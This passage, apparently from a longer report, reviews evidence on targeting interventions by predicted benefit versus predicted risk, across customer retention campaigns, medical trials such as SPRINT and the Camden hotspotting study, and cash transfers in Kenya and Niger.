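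profit lift = (reduction in the chance of leaving) × (value of keeping the customer) − (cost of the offer)

Lemmens and Gupta (2020), in *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, built this goal into the training of the model. Their loss function penalizes prediction errors according to the expected profit lift, whereas ordinary losses penalize errors of the same size equally for every customer. Training therefore focuses on reducing errors for customers for whom a wrong decision would be expensive. The model ranks customers by the offer's effect on churn and later cash flows, minus its cost, and helps the company choose how many to contact. This is a form of the decision-aware learning described earlier, with profit as the outcome.

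In two field experiments, this approach produced significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models did. Lemmens and Gupta told the Rotterdam School of Management that the companies needed no new incentives because they changed only whom they targeted. The researchers speculate that a single campaign could raise a firm's overall profits by at least 4 percent.

The result supports matching the training objective to the company's goal, but it doesn't isolate the advantage of ranking by benefit over ranking by risk, because the method also accounts for what each customer is worth. A company could add that value to a risk score without estimating the effects of its offers. Lemmens explained to the data analytics center ECDA that a company can do nothing to keep some customers, and targeting by risk score would still include them.

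*A predict-and-optimize approach to profit-driven churn prevention* (2023) also trains a model to reduce the gap between its decisions and the best possible ones, and tests it on data from a Chilean mutual fund company. It treats overlooking a customer who is likely to leave as a costly error. The error is costly only if the offer would have kept the customer, so this kind of method still needs an estimate of the offer's effect.

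### Later evidence from marketing

In *Why you should stop predicting customer churn and start using uplift modeling* (2021), published three years after *Retention Futility*, Devriendt, Berrevoets and Verbeke still considered the evidence inconclusive. Few case studies had directly compared churn models with models that predict benefit, which marketing researchers call *uplift*, and researchers had scored the models with different measures. Devriendt and colleagues proposed a profit measure for uplift models and applied it to a customer retention campaign, where the uplift models did better than the churn models.

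Some reported successes compare benefit-based targeting with something other than a risk ranking. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) describes a company that sent a retention offer to all its customers and saw churn rise to 10 percent. When it used an uplift model to choose 30 percent of customers for the offer, churn fell from 9 to 7.8 percent. This is evidence against sending the offer to everyone, but choosing customers with a risk model might also have led to less churn than sending it to everyone.

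Two recent randomized tests covered customers at all levels of risk. In *Segment Discovery* (2024), a company sent messages encouraging customers to learn about its services. The messages had almost no effect on customers who were likely to stay and tended to drive away those at higher risk. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) reports that retention messages had a similar effect on the customers most likely to leave. The company in this second test had been messaging everyone whose retention score was below 0.391. A policy based on estimated benefit selected 6.47 percent of customers, far fewer than before, and raised the retention rate by 2.35 percent in relative terms. Since the two policies had different budgets, some of this gain may have come simply from sending fewer harmful messages.

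The largest recent study, *Learning from Many Experiments* (Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026), supports a more cautious view of how much targeting can achieve. It analyzed 140 marketing campaigns that a mobile phone company in the Middle East ran over about two years, covering about 580,000 customers. Each week, the company randomly withheld its offers from some eligible customers. Choosing customers by predicted benefit raised revenue compared with both the company's own policy and random selection. The average gain was modest, although it exceeded 10 percent in some campaigns. The study didn't rank customers by risk, so it doesn't show whether targeting by benefit works better than targeting by risk.

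About two-thirds of the variation in effects came from lasting differences between customers that their recorded characteristics did not explain. Ebbes and colleagues could estimate these differences because the same customers took part in many experiments, which isn't possible with a model trained on one experiment. Customers also responded less the more offers they had already received, and recovered only slowly, so an estimate of the effect of someone's first message may be too high for their tenth.

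Most of these comparisons also assume that an offer affects only the person who gets it. In a field experiment with nearly 6,000 mobile phone customers, Ascarza, Ebbes and colleagues found that a campaign made targeted customers' contacts, who had received no offer, less likely to leave. A rule that adds up individual benefits leaves out this effect and could pass over well-connected customers who barely respond themselves.

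### How far these results apply elsewhere

The interventions in these trials were weak, and a weak nudge may do little for the people at highest risk. Targeting by risk did worse than a lottery in New York, but that is little reason to expect the same result with a year of supportive housing or an intensive tutoring program. Retention offers can also backfire because contacting customers can remind them to leave. Some interventions outside marketing backfire too, but usually for other reasons.

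Targeting also has limited value when help is cheap and harmless. Athey and colleagues found no sign that the reminders discouraged any students from filing, and they acknowledge that their rules would mainly spare some students messages that do little for them. A college that can afford to text everyone should do so. The choice of ranking matters more for retention offers, which can drive customers away, and for services with few places.

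These experiments were also unusually easy to run. Withholding a text message from a random group costs little and raises few objections, and the results arrive within months. Even with over 25,000 students, the causal forest's estimates were so noisy that a three-number equation did at least as well. An agency with a few hundred places in a caseworker program would have much less data.

The outcomes were short-term too. The New York trial counted forms filed by a deadline that wasn't binding, and some of the additional early filers might have filed later anyway. The plan-recommendation experiment followed customers for three months, too short to measure their long-term value. Earlier filing may well help students stay in college. Castleman and Page (2016), whom Athey and colleagues cite, found that text messages encouraging students to apply for aid raised retention into the second year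 by 14 percent. But that is an average effect, and the students whose filing responds most to a reminder may not be the ones it keeps in college. A rule trained on filing would not distinguish between them.

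## Evidence from medicine

The case for ranking people by risk is stronger in medicine than in marketing. Many treatments reduce everyone's risk of a bad outcome by roughly the same fraction, so the patients at highest risk gain the most. Researchers can check this assumption in many randomized trials. It often holds, but in some cases the sickest patients gained nothing.

### Why doctors start with high-risk patients

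Researchers use the term *risk magnification* to mean that absolute benefit grows with baseline risk. Many treatment guidelines reserve costly or risky treatments for high-risk patients for this reason. Yadlowsky and colleagues describe a 2017 US guideline for people whose systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) is 130 to 139 mmHg. It recommended drugs only for those with at least a 10 percent risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. A 2021 update added low-risk patients whose pressure stays high after three to six months of lifestyle changes.

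Kent and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 by reanalyzing 32 large trials. According to Rekkas and colleagues, the reanalysis showed substantial differences in absolute benefit between low-risk and high-risk patients.

### The PATH statement

Trial reports usually compare benefit between one pair of groups at a time, such as men and women or people with and without diabetes. Testing many small groups produces false positives and misses real differences. A doctor also can't tell from these comparisons how to treat an older woman with diabetes, because she belongs to several groups at once.

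In 2020, Kent and colleagues published guidance on combining many characteristics, called the Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) statement. Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, describe the two approaches it distinguishes:

- *Risk modeling* combines a patient's characteristics into a single predicted risk. Researchers then measure the treatment's effect at each level of risk, for example in four equal groups.
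- *Effect modeling* estimates each patient's benefit directly from many characteristics, with a regression or a method such as a causal forest.

The statement recommends risk modeling whenever a trial finds an overall effect. It reserves effect modeling mainly for cases where researchers already know or strongly suspect which characteristics change the effect. It advises caution with either approach when the trial finds no overall effect.

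Unlike risk-based targeting, risk modeling requires outcomes from both treated and untreated patients, and it can show that benefit falls at the highest risks. In this way it resembles the hybrid rule from the student-aid trial, so evidence for risk modeling doesn't justify ranking patients by risk without first measuring benefit.

Rekkas and colleagues, several of whom worked on the PATH statement, compared versions of risk modeling in 648 simulated scenarios. One version assumes that treatment changes everyone's odds by the same factor. Another lets the effect change steadily with risk:

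log-odds of a bad outcome = δ₀ + δ₁ · ℓ + δ₂ · T + δ₃ · ℓ · T

Here ℓ is the log-odds of the patient's predicted baseline risk, and T is 1 for treated patients. If δ₃ is zero, this is the simple hybrid rule. A third version replaces the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve. The table gives the typical error in predicted benefit, in percentage points, for trials of 4,250 patients in which a fifth of untreated patients had the bad outcome:

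| True pattern | Same odds ratio for all | Effect changes steadily with risk | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same odds ratio for all | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Strong steady change with risk | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Strong curved change with risk | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The middle model is a sensible default because it loses little accuracy when the simplest assumption is true and avoids large errors when that assumption is false. With 17,000 patients, however, the flexible curve did better where the true pattern was strongly curved.

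In most of the simulations, benefit depended only on baseline risk, apart from side effects that were equally likely for everyone. This favors methods based on risk. In a smaller set, particular patient characteristics also changed the treatment's effect. Errors were larger there, but the middle model remained a good choice. Rekkas and colleagues also cite earlier simulations in which models with many separate interactions often predicted the wrong amount of benefit, although they were better at distinguishing between patients when some characteristics did change the effect.

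In a real trial of two clot-dissolving drugs in 30,510 heart attack patients, the simplest model was enough, and predicted benefit rose with risk under every model. But the *c-for-benefit*, which measures how well a model distinguishes patients by benefit, was only 0.525, barely better than guessing. Even a very large trial with a clear pattern may therefore reveal little about which individuals will benefit.

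### How often benefit rises with risk

Selby and colleagues reviewed 65 reports that cited the PATH statement and modeled benefit in randomized trials. The original researchers claimed differences in benefit in 23 of 31 risk-modeling analyses. In 13 of the 23, the relative effect was about the same at every level of risk, so absolute benefit rose with risk. In another five, the relative effect was larger at high risk. Ranking patients by risk would therefore have put them in roughly the right order of benefit in 18 of the 23. In the remaining five, the relative benefit was confined to patients at intermediate risk (three analyses) or at the lowest risk (two).

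These examples from the review include both patterns:

| Treatment | Which patients benefited |
|---|---|
| Apixaban to prevent blood clots in cancer patients | The third at highest risk; the rest had more bleeding and no benefit |
| Implanted defibrillators for heart failure | Mainly the third and fourth fifths of risk, not the top fifth |
| A nurse-led program after sepsis | The middle half |
| Vitamin A for extremely premature infants | The half at lower risk; no sign of benefit in the top quarter |
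| Full-dose heparin for hospitalized COVID-19 patients | The 60 percent at lowest risk; apparent harm in the top 30 percent |

Bad outcomes were common in the defibrillator, sepsis and vitamin A trials, affecting 27 to 61 percent of patients. Selby and colleagues suggest that patients at extreme risk may have irreversible disease, or may face other causes of the same outcome that the treatment doesn't address. These patients resemble group A in the earlier four-group example.

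Selby and colleagues judged 20 of the 23 claims from risk models credible (87 percent), compared with 10 of 31 from effect models (32 percent), which estimate benefit directly. The scoring favors risk models because it gives credit for testing a single characteristic with strong prior support, such as a risk score. Two of the reviewers also helped produce the PATH statement. But their examples show that effect models can be unreliable. Two teams analyzed the same trial of blood thinners, and only one found differences in benefit. In another study, the results of some algorithms depended on the random numbers used to start them.

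Testing an effect model on new patients made the biggest difference to its credibility. Nine of the ten credible effect models had passed such a test, usually in another trial. One of them, for corticosteroids in pneumonia, predicted that nearly half of patients would gain nothing from treatment, while a risk model identified 36 percent as having almost nothing to gain. The effect model did better than the risk model in two further trials. It relied mainly on C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that the risk model did not include. Of the seven reports that used both approaches, this was the only one in which effect modeling added anything new.

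Effect models can also help when every patient must get one of two treatments. Buell and colleagues (2024) studied oxygen targets for patients on ventilators, where earlier trials had found no overall difference between high and low targets. Their model identified some patients who did better with low targets and others who did better with high ones, and the pattern held in a second trial. A doctor could not choose between the targets from a patient's predicted risk of death alone.

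### A blood pressure rule that looked five times better

Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) argue for ranking patients by benefit in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach*. They combined two US-led trials that randomly assigned patients to a systolic blood pressure target below 120 mmHg or below 140 mmHg. The Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial (SPRINT) enrolled people without diabetes, and the blood pressure part of the Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes trial (ACCORD-BP) enrolled people with diabetes.

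The "high-benefit" rule selected for intensive treatment everyone for whom a causal forest predicted any reduction in heart attacks, strokes and similar events over three years. The main "high-risk" rule selected everyone with a systolic blood pressure of at least 130 mm Hg. The average benefit among the people selected was 9.36 percentage points under the high-benefit rule and 1.65 under the high-risk rule.

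The rules selected different numbers of people, as the table shows. The last column is the number of people multiplied by their average benefit. The last row is based on the raw event rates, which were 9.3 percent with standard treatment and 7.7 percent with intensive treatment.

| Who gets intensive treatment | People selected | Average benefit (points) | Events averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted benefit above zero | 8,563 (80%) | 9.36 | about 801 |
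| Systolic pressure of at least 130 | 7,943 (74%) | 1.65 | about 131 |
| Ten-year risk of at least 20% (Framingham score) | 6,167 (58%) | 2.23 | about 138 |
| Ten-year risk of at least 10% (pooled cohort equations) | 8,917 (84%) | 1.91 | about 170 |
| Everyone | 10,672 (100%) | 1.59 | about 169 |

The difference in budgets is too small to explain the gap. More importantly, the first row is very hard to reconcile with the last. Treating everyone averts about 169 events. If treating 8,563 people averts 801, then treating the other 2,109 must cause about 632 extra events, raising their risk by 30 percentage points. The rule would also have to prevent about 81 percent of the roughly 990 events expected under standard treatment, whereas intensive treatment reduced events by 25 percent in SPRINT.

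Numbers like these are typical of a model tested on the same patients it was trained on. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa report that they used ten-fold cross-fitting to avoid this, but two of their checks are hard to reconcile. The calibration regression gave a barely significant slope of 0.54 (P = 0.045), which is weak evidence that benefit really varies between patients. The c-for-benefit was 0.90, which would mean that the model could separate patients by benefit almost perfectly. The published description doesn't explain the discrepancy, and until someone does, the figure of 9.36 points is poor evidence of what benefit-based targeting can achieve.

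The comparison rule was also weak. Both trials enrolled only people whose systolic pressure was at least 130 at screening, most of whom were at high cardiovascular risk for other reasons too. A cut-off of 130 at the start of treatment therefore mainly excluded people whose reading had dropped since screening. The rule's average benefit was 1.65 points, almost the same as the 1.59 expected from choosing people by lottery.

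The Framingham score, which combines blood pressure with age, cholesterol, smoking and other factors, is a fairer example of risk-based targeting than blood pressure alone. Treating the 58 percent of patients it selected captured about four-fifths of the gain from treating everyone. The confidence interval for the average benefit among these patients runs from 0.68 to 3.70 points, so the score's advantage over choosing the same number of patients at random is uncertain.

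Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa got similar results after reweighting the trial patients to resemble US adults at high cardiovascular risk. This analysis used the same trial outcomes, so it was not an independent test, and they call for validation on other data.

### Other analyses of the same two trials

Yadlowsky and colleagues ran a stricter test, training rules on one trial and testing them on the other. They compared two benefit models, including a causal forest adapted to the time until an event, with three risk scores. None of the five ranked patients by benefit significantly better than chance in either trial. In ACCORD-BP, the estimates for the causal forest and one of the risk scores were worse than chance. Even with 13,604 usable patients across the two trials, the researchers couldn't tell whether benefit hardly varied or the trials were too small to detect the variation.

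Their result conflicts with that of Basu, Sussman and colleagues (2017), who fitted a model to SPRINT data and checked it on ACCORD-BP in *Benefit and harm of intensive blood pressure treatment*. Over five years, intensive treatment lowered the risk of cardiovascular events by 4.2 percentage points in the SPRINT patients with the highest predicted benefit, 1.3 points in the middle group and 0.6 points in the lowest, where the effect was not significant. The top group in ACCORD-BP also had a significant reduction. Yadlowsky and colleagues write that they corresponded with the researchers behind this and another positive study, and found problems in methods or reporting that would tend to invalidate some of the findings.

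Even Basu and colleagues' top group gained less than half of the 9.36 percentage points that Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa report for 80 percent of patients. Basu and colleagues also modeled serious side effects, such as fainting and kidney failure. Treatment raised the rate of these by 3.8 percentage points in the group with the highest predicted harm, but did not raise it significantly in the group with the lowest. A rule based only on heart attacks and strokes would leave out a harm about as large as the benefit.

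Two other analyses of SPRINT support starting with high-risk patients. Bress and colleagues (2021), whose study is included in Selby and colleagues' review, found a similar relative effect at every level of risk but very little absolute benefit in the lowest-risk quarter of patients. *The Effects of Intensive Blood Pressure Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* found that intensive treatment reduced events in patients with a ten-year risk of at least 10 percent.

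Analysts disagree partly because they start from different assumptions. If treatment has the same relative effect on every patient's risk, high-risk patients must gain more in absolute terms. SPRINT provides no clear evidence against this assumption, but its data are also too noisy to rule out an equal absolute benefit for everyone. Many other trials support a constant relative effect, which is a reason to prefer that assumption here.

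High blood pressure alone may be a poor guide to who benefits from intensive treatment. In *Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects for Intensive Blood Pressure Therapy*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2022) sorted SPRINT patients into four groups by the components of the Framingham score and applied the same groups to ACCORD-BP. In the group that had the highest blood pressure and took no drugs for it when the trial began, intensive treatment raised the risk of acute coronary syndrome without a heart attack by 1.2 percentage points in SPRINT and 2.3 in ACCORD-BP. The same harm appeared in both trials, which supports the finding, but the researchers examined six outcomes in four groups, and the ACCORD-BP result was only just significant (P = 0.046).

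### Trials with little variation to exploit

Some newer studies suggest that there is often little variation in treatment effects for benefit models to detect. *Causal Forests in Practice* applied a causal forest to a randomized trial of healthy food subsidies in Canada. The predictions differed from person to person, but neither the calibration regression nor a test of the ranking found meaningful variation in the true effects. The subsidy also had no clear average effect, which under the PATH statement would have been a reason for caution from the start.

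*Identifying systemic vulnerability phenotypes associated with programmed regimens in frozen embryo transfer* used a causal forest to estimate how much one way of preparing patients for embryo transfer raised the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication. The estimated increase ranged only from 1.05 to 2.18 percentage points across 2,541 participants. Because the method appeared to raise everyone's risk, a doctor considering only pre-eclampsia would make the same choice for every patient.

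A model can also detect some variation in benefit and still be useless for setting priorities. In *Regular physical activity is associated with slightly lower subsequent depressive symptoms*, an observational study of Chinese adults, the causal forest showed some signal in the calibration regression but could not reliably rank people by expected benefit.

### Medicaid and people who had spent nothing on health care

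Oregon used a lottery in 2008 to let some low-income adults apply for Medicaid, a US public health insurance program. The original study found clear improvements in mental health but no significant average effect on blood pressure.

Inoue describes two later analyses that looked for differences behind these averages. Not everyone who won the lottery enrolled, so the researchers combined causal forests with an instrumental-variable method, which compares winners with losers and scales up the difference to account for winners who stayed uninsured. It estimates the effect of insurance only for people who enrolled because they won. *Heterogeneity within the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Hattab, Doherty and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of winning on enrollment varied by age and race.

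The people whose blood pressure improved most had little or no earlier health spending. A score based on past costs, like the health-cost algorithm described earlier, would tend to rank them at the bottom. Low spending can mean that a person is healthy, but it can also mean that they couldn't afford to have their high blood pressure treated, which insurance can change.

Depression fell most among older people with extensive physical or mental health conditions, which is closer to what risk-based targeting assumes. Who should get priority for the same program therefore seems to depend on the outcome. The blood pressure finding is weaker than the depression finding because it comes from a search for responsive groups after the study had found no significant average effect.

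### Preventable hospital readmissions

US hospitals pay penalties when too many patients return within 30 days, so many predict which patients are likely to come back and offer them extra support. Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, introduced such a program at its 21 hospitals in Northern California between January 2016 and May 2017. Patients whose predicted risk of readmission or death was at least 25 percent got a call from a case manager soon after going home, help arranging a doctor's appointment, and further calls for a month. Those with a risk of at least 45 percent got more frequent calls.

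An earlier evaluation estimated that the program prevented about 1,200 readmissions and 300 deaths a year, but the program seemed somewhat less effective for patients at higher risk. In *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*, Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020) then applied a causal forest to records of about 1.5 million hospital stays to estimate how much each patient would benefit. They estimate that targeting by benefit could prevent nearly four times as many readmissions a year as targeting by risk.

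The direction of this result is plausible. Patients below the cut-off account for most readmissions, and some of them may need only a reminder about their medicines or an appointment. The size is much less certain. Nobody below the 25 percent cut-off was assigned to the program, which violates the overlap condition, so any estimate of their benefit has to extrapolate from patients at higher risk. Some of the gain might also come from treating more people, because the researchers argue for looking beyond a small high-risk group. The data come from before and after the program began, so other changes in care over the same years could also have affected the estimates.

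A hospital could settle the question by offering the program to a random selection of patients on both sides of the cut-off.

### The Camden trial and regression to the mean

A randomized trial has tested support after a hospital stay for patients at very high risk. In Camden, New Jersey, a nonprofit coalition sent teams of nurses, social workers and community health workers to help patients with complex medical and social problems who kept returning to the hospital. The program became a national model for "hotspotting", which means finding the patients who use the most care and concentrating help on them. Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 800 of these patients to the program or to usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3 percent of the program group and 61.7 percent of the control group had returned to the hospital. The confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about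 6 percentage points.

Looking only at patients in the program would have made it seem effective, because their admissions fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrollment and the six months after. Admissions in the control group fell by a similar amount.

This is *regression to the mean*. A person's hospital use in any period depends partly on lasting illness and partly on temporary events, such as an infection or a fall. People whose recent use is extreme tend to have had an unusual number of temporary events, and these are less common in the next period whether or not anyone helps. If average use μ and its spread stay the same, and use in one period has a correlation of r with use in the next, a straight-line forecast is:

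expected next use = μ + r · (last use − μ)

Suppose the average is one admission every six months and r is 0.5. A patient with five admissions in the last six months can then expect 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 in the next six, a fall of 40 percent without any intervention. A program that enrolls such patients will look successful even if it does nothing. The same effect probably helps explain why many participants in the blood pressure trials had lower readings when treatment began than at screening.

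An agency that ranks people by recent use therefore faces two separate problems. The first is that recent use overstates how badly the people at the top are likely to do, which a good risk model can correct by learning the value of r from old records. The second is that the program may not reduce the risk of the people it selects. In Camden, the selection did find people at very high risk, since more than three in five control patients returned to the hospital. Correcting the forecast wouldn't have helped, because the program did not detectably reduce that risk.

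The trial doesn't show that other patients would have gained more, since it enrolled only people with very high use.

### Lung cancer screening

Even when a treatment has a constant relative effect, the ranking can depend on how benefit is measured. Screening smokers with CT scans can catch lung cancer early enough to treat. Suppose it prevents a fifth of lung cancer deaths in everyone, and compare two invented smokers:

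| | Age 78, with heart disease | Age 60, otherwise healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying from lung cancer without screening | 6% | 3% |
| Reduction from screening | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Years of life gained if screening prevents the death | 4 | 18 |
| Average gain per person screened | 18 days | 39 days |

Ranking by risk or by deaths prevented puts the older smoker first. Ranking by expected years of life gained puts the younger one first, because heart disease or another illness is likely to kill the older smoker soon.

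Cheung and colleagues (2019) compared selecting US smokers for screening by their risk of lung cancer with selecting them by how much life they could expect to gain from it. Their models predicted that selecting by life gained would add more years of life in total but prevent somewhat fewer lung cancer deaths. It would also shift screening towards younger people with fewer other illnesses.

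## Evidence from cash transfers, job services and pretrial supervision

Programs that give money to poor households usually look for the poorest. A large cash experiment in western Kenya made it possible to check whether the poorest also gain the most. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues randomized 653 villages, and over 10,500 poor households got one-time transfers of about $1,000 from the charity GiveDirectly. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, used the same experiment to compare two targeting rules, one favoring the poorest households and the other favoring those whom the money helped most. (Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly.)

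### Who gained most from cash in Kenya

GiveDirectly offered the money to every household with a thatched roof in the chosen villages, or 35 to 40 percent of households. The transfer equaled 75 percent of an average household's yearly spending and arrived in three payments over eight months. Researchers surveyed households 9 to 31 months after the program's start date in each village. They also randomized the timing, so they could average the effects over nearly two years. The targeting analysis covers 4,749 eligible households.

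The researchers used 16 facts about each household that an aid agency could plausibly collect, such as its size, whether it owned livestock and how many meals its members had eaten the day before. They used a random forest to predict consumption per person without the transfer from these facts. Low predicted consumption corresponds to high baseline risk. They used a causal forest to predict how much the transfer would raise the household's total consumption.

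Haushofer and colleagues then marked the half of households with the lowest predicted consumption and the half with the largest predicted effect. These halves could overlap. Each household's predictions came from models trained on other households. The researchers measured the actual effect in each half by comparing households that got the transfer with households that didn't. They repeated the procedure 150 times with different random splits of the data and averaged the results.

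The table shows the results from the working-paper version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in dollars adjusted for local prices. The researchers formed the two halves separately for each outcome.

| | Poorest half | All eligible households | Most affected half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption per person without the transfer | 503 | 729 | 911 |
| Gain in household consumption | 247 | 310 | 405 |
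| Gain in household assets | 154 | 182 | 188 |
| Gain in household income | 79 | 85 | 94 |

People in the poorest half consumed 45 percent less than people in the half most affected by the transfer, but the transfer raised household consumption 64 percent more in the most affected half than in the poorest half. Choosing the poorest half therefore produced a smaller total gain than a lottery would have. Only 26 percent of the poorest half were also in the most affected half, compared with the 50 percent expected if poverty and benefit were unrelated.

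These differences are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the gap in consumption gains runs from $268 in favor of the most affected half to $31 in favor of the poorest half. The researchers could reject the hypothesis that consumption rose by the same amount in every household, but they could not reject equal gains in assets or income.

Household size was the most important predictor of both poverty and benefit. Measured by consumption, households in the poorest half averaged 3.0 members and those in the most affected half averaged 6.0. Larger households had more working-age adults, so they may have been better able to spare someone for a risky but profitable venture. They may also have been short of credit. In the most affected half, 62 percent had recently taken out a loan and 27 percent had been refused one, compared with 46 and 22 percent in the poorest half.

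The average gain divided by the average household size is about $83 per person in the poorest half and $67 in the most affected half. So the poorest half gained less per transfer but probably more per person. Haushofer and colleagues use the household's total gain because every transfer cost the same, however many people shared it. Total gain is the right measure for a planner who wants to increase total consumption as much as possible with a fixed number of transfers.

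### What a planner would choose

Most planners would care about both poverty and total gains. To represent such a planner, Haushofer and colleagues converted consumption per person, y, into welfare:

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) / α

The number α sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become better off. If α is zero, W(y) is simply y, and a dollar counts the same for everyone. For a household with n members, consumption y₀ per person without the transfer and a total gain of Δ, the increase in welfare is:

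n · [W(y₀ + Δ/n) − W(y₀)]

The planner computes this from each household's predictions, averages it over time, and picks the half of households with the largest increases.

Of two households that match the averages above, one has three members, consumes $503 per person and would gain $247 in total. The other has six members, consumes $911 per person and would gain $405 in total. With α at zero, the larger household ranks first. At 0.001, it still ranks first, with a welfare gain of 157 compared with 143. At 0.0075, the smaller, poorer household ranks first, with a welfare gain about 12 times as large as the other's.

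The next table gives the published results for consumption. The second column shows the value of a dollar to someone consuming $503 relative to a dollar to someone consuming $911.

| α | Relative value of a dollar to the poorer person | Share of the poorest half chosen | Share of the most affected half chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
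| 0.0075 | 21 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | 455 | 96% | 29% |

An α of 0.001 is close to the average that other researchers estimated from the choices of participants at a laboratory in Nairobi. A planner with that value would choose a mix of households, favoring those with large gains. Choosing almost exactly the poorest half makes sense only if a dollar is worth many times more to the poorer person, so Haushofer and colleagues conclude that targeting by poverty alone requires extremely redistributive preferences. They also tried a logarithmic welfare function, which values a given percentage gain about equally for everyone. A planner using that function would choose 43 percent of the poorest half and 78 percent of the most affected half.

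The working paper by Haushofer and colleagues made a stronger case against targeting the poorest than the published version did. At the highest α, the planner chose only 36 percent of the poorest half in the working paper, compared with 96 percent in the published results. Anyone citing the study should use the published figures, because they show that a planner who cares enough about poverty would choose the poorest.

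Selecting by benefit would also shift money away from widows, who make up 36 percent of the poorest half and 12 percent of the most affected half. The researchers tested an adjustment based on Indonesian villages, where residents had ranked their neighbors for aid and given widows extra priority. With similar priority for Kenyan widows and α at 0.001, the planner chose 59 percent of the poorest half, up from 54 percent.

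### Food security and spillovers

Food security was an exception to the trade-off. The researchers combined answers to questions about skipped meals and hunger into an index, on which the poorest half gained 0.14 and the most affected half 0.12. But household spending on food rose by $73 in the poorest half and $131 in the most affected half. Both differences could be due to chance.

The measures probably give different results because of household size. Whether people skip meals depends on how much food there is per person, and a large household has to divide the same transfer among more people. Haushofer and colleagues prefer total food consumption for this reason. An agency that wants to prevent hunger could reasonably prefer the index, and would then have little reason to pass over the poorest.

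The money also helped people who didn't receive it. Egger and colleagues estimate a local multiplier of 2.5, meaning each dollar transferred raised local economic activity by about $2.50. A shopkeeper in a village that got transfers might have gained mainly because the neighbors had more to spend. The causal forest could then overestimate the benefit of the shopkeeper's own transfer.

Haushofer and colleagues looked for such patterns among households that got no money. In villages without transfers, they compared eligible households near many recipients with those near few. The forest predicted that nearby transfers would raise consumption by $32 in the half it ranked as most affected, but the measured effect was a loss of $119. Among ineligible households in villages that did get transfers, the half ranked as most affected gained $53, less than the average of $147.

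The forest evidently couldn't predict who would benefit from other people's transfers, so spillovers are less likely to have produced the main result. This evidence is limited because each check used only about 2,400 households and neither isolated spillovers among recipients in the same village.

Recipients may also differ in how much they help their neighbors. The trial can't measure this well because GiveDirectly used the same eligibility rule everywhere. The researchers roughly estimate that detecting spillovers from a group that is 4 percent of the population would take an experiment 100 times larger than one designed to detect direct effects. They suspect that households with large gains also spend more locally, which would strengthen the case for targeting by benefit.

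### Why simpler regressions misjudged who would gain

Haushofer and colleagues repeated the analysis with ordinary linear regression and with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak relationships towards zero. They used each as a T-learner, the earlier method of subtracting one outcome prediction from another. This is the table for consumption:

| Method | Consumption per person, poorest half | Gain in poorest half: predicted, measured | Gain in most affected half: predicted, measured |
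|---|---|---|---|
| Forests | 503 | 247, 247 | 326, 405 |
| Lasso | 491 | 290, 322 | 494, 314 |
| Linear regression | 517 | 450, 335 | 821, 351 |

Linear regression predicted a gain of $821 for the half of households it ranked as most affected, but their measured gain was $351, not much above the overall average of $310. The lasso was no better than random selection at finding households with large gains.

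The subtraction helps explain the failure. Suppose the small households without transfers in the sample happened to have a bad year. A regression would then predict low consumption for small households in general, and it would predict a large benefit for them because it subtracts that low figure from their predicted consumption with the transfer. The same error makes poor households look more responsive than they are. Linear regression put 59 percent of its poorest half in its most affected half, so a planner relying on it would have seen much less conflict between the two goals.

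The comparison also shows a weakness in the main result. The half of households that the lasso identified as poorest was slightly poorer than the half the forests identified, yet it gained $322, a little more than average. When the researchers used forests with a different, automatically selected set of household characteristics, the poorest half gained $308, almost exactly the average, while the most affected half still gained $397.

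The trial therefore supports the claim that some households gain more than others and that forests can identify many of those that do. The evidence that the poorest gain less than average is weaker, so ranking by poverty may have been worse than a lottery in this program or about as good as one.

### Cash transfers in Niger and Morocco

A national program in Niger produced a different result. It paid poor households about $20 a month for two years. In its villages, 85 percent of households were poor, but the program could afford to cover only about 43 percent of households. Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, randomly assigned 318 villages to one of three ways of choosing recipients. In some villages, committees of residents ranked their neighbors. Others used a *proxy-means test*, a formula that predicts consumption from household characteristics,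 and the rest used a formula that predicts food insecurity.

The consumption formula selected poorer people than the committees did. Its recipients consumed about 15 percent less per person, and 93 percent of them were poor, compared with 85 percent of the committees' recipients. They also seemed to benefit more. A few months into the program, the estimated effect on food security was 11 percent larger among the formula's recipients than among the committees', although this was significant only at the 10 percent level. The effect on food stocks was 23 to 37 percent larger under the formula than under the other two methods. Measures of hunger and of conflict between households showed no differences. The published version, Premand and Schnitzer (2021), also reports larger effects on some outcomes under the formula than under the committees.

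Despite the lottery among villages, this comparison of benefits isn't randomized, because each method selected different kinds of recipients. Premand and Schnitzer therefore compared how much the groups' outcomes changed over time, which is fair only if the groups would have changed by the same amount without the money. The formula's recipients started with smaller food stocks and might have caught up somewhat anyway. The researchers found no corresponding differences among people who weren't selected, which is somewhat reassuring.

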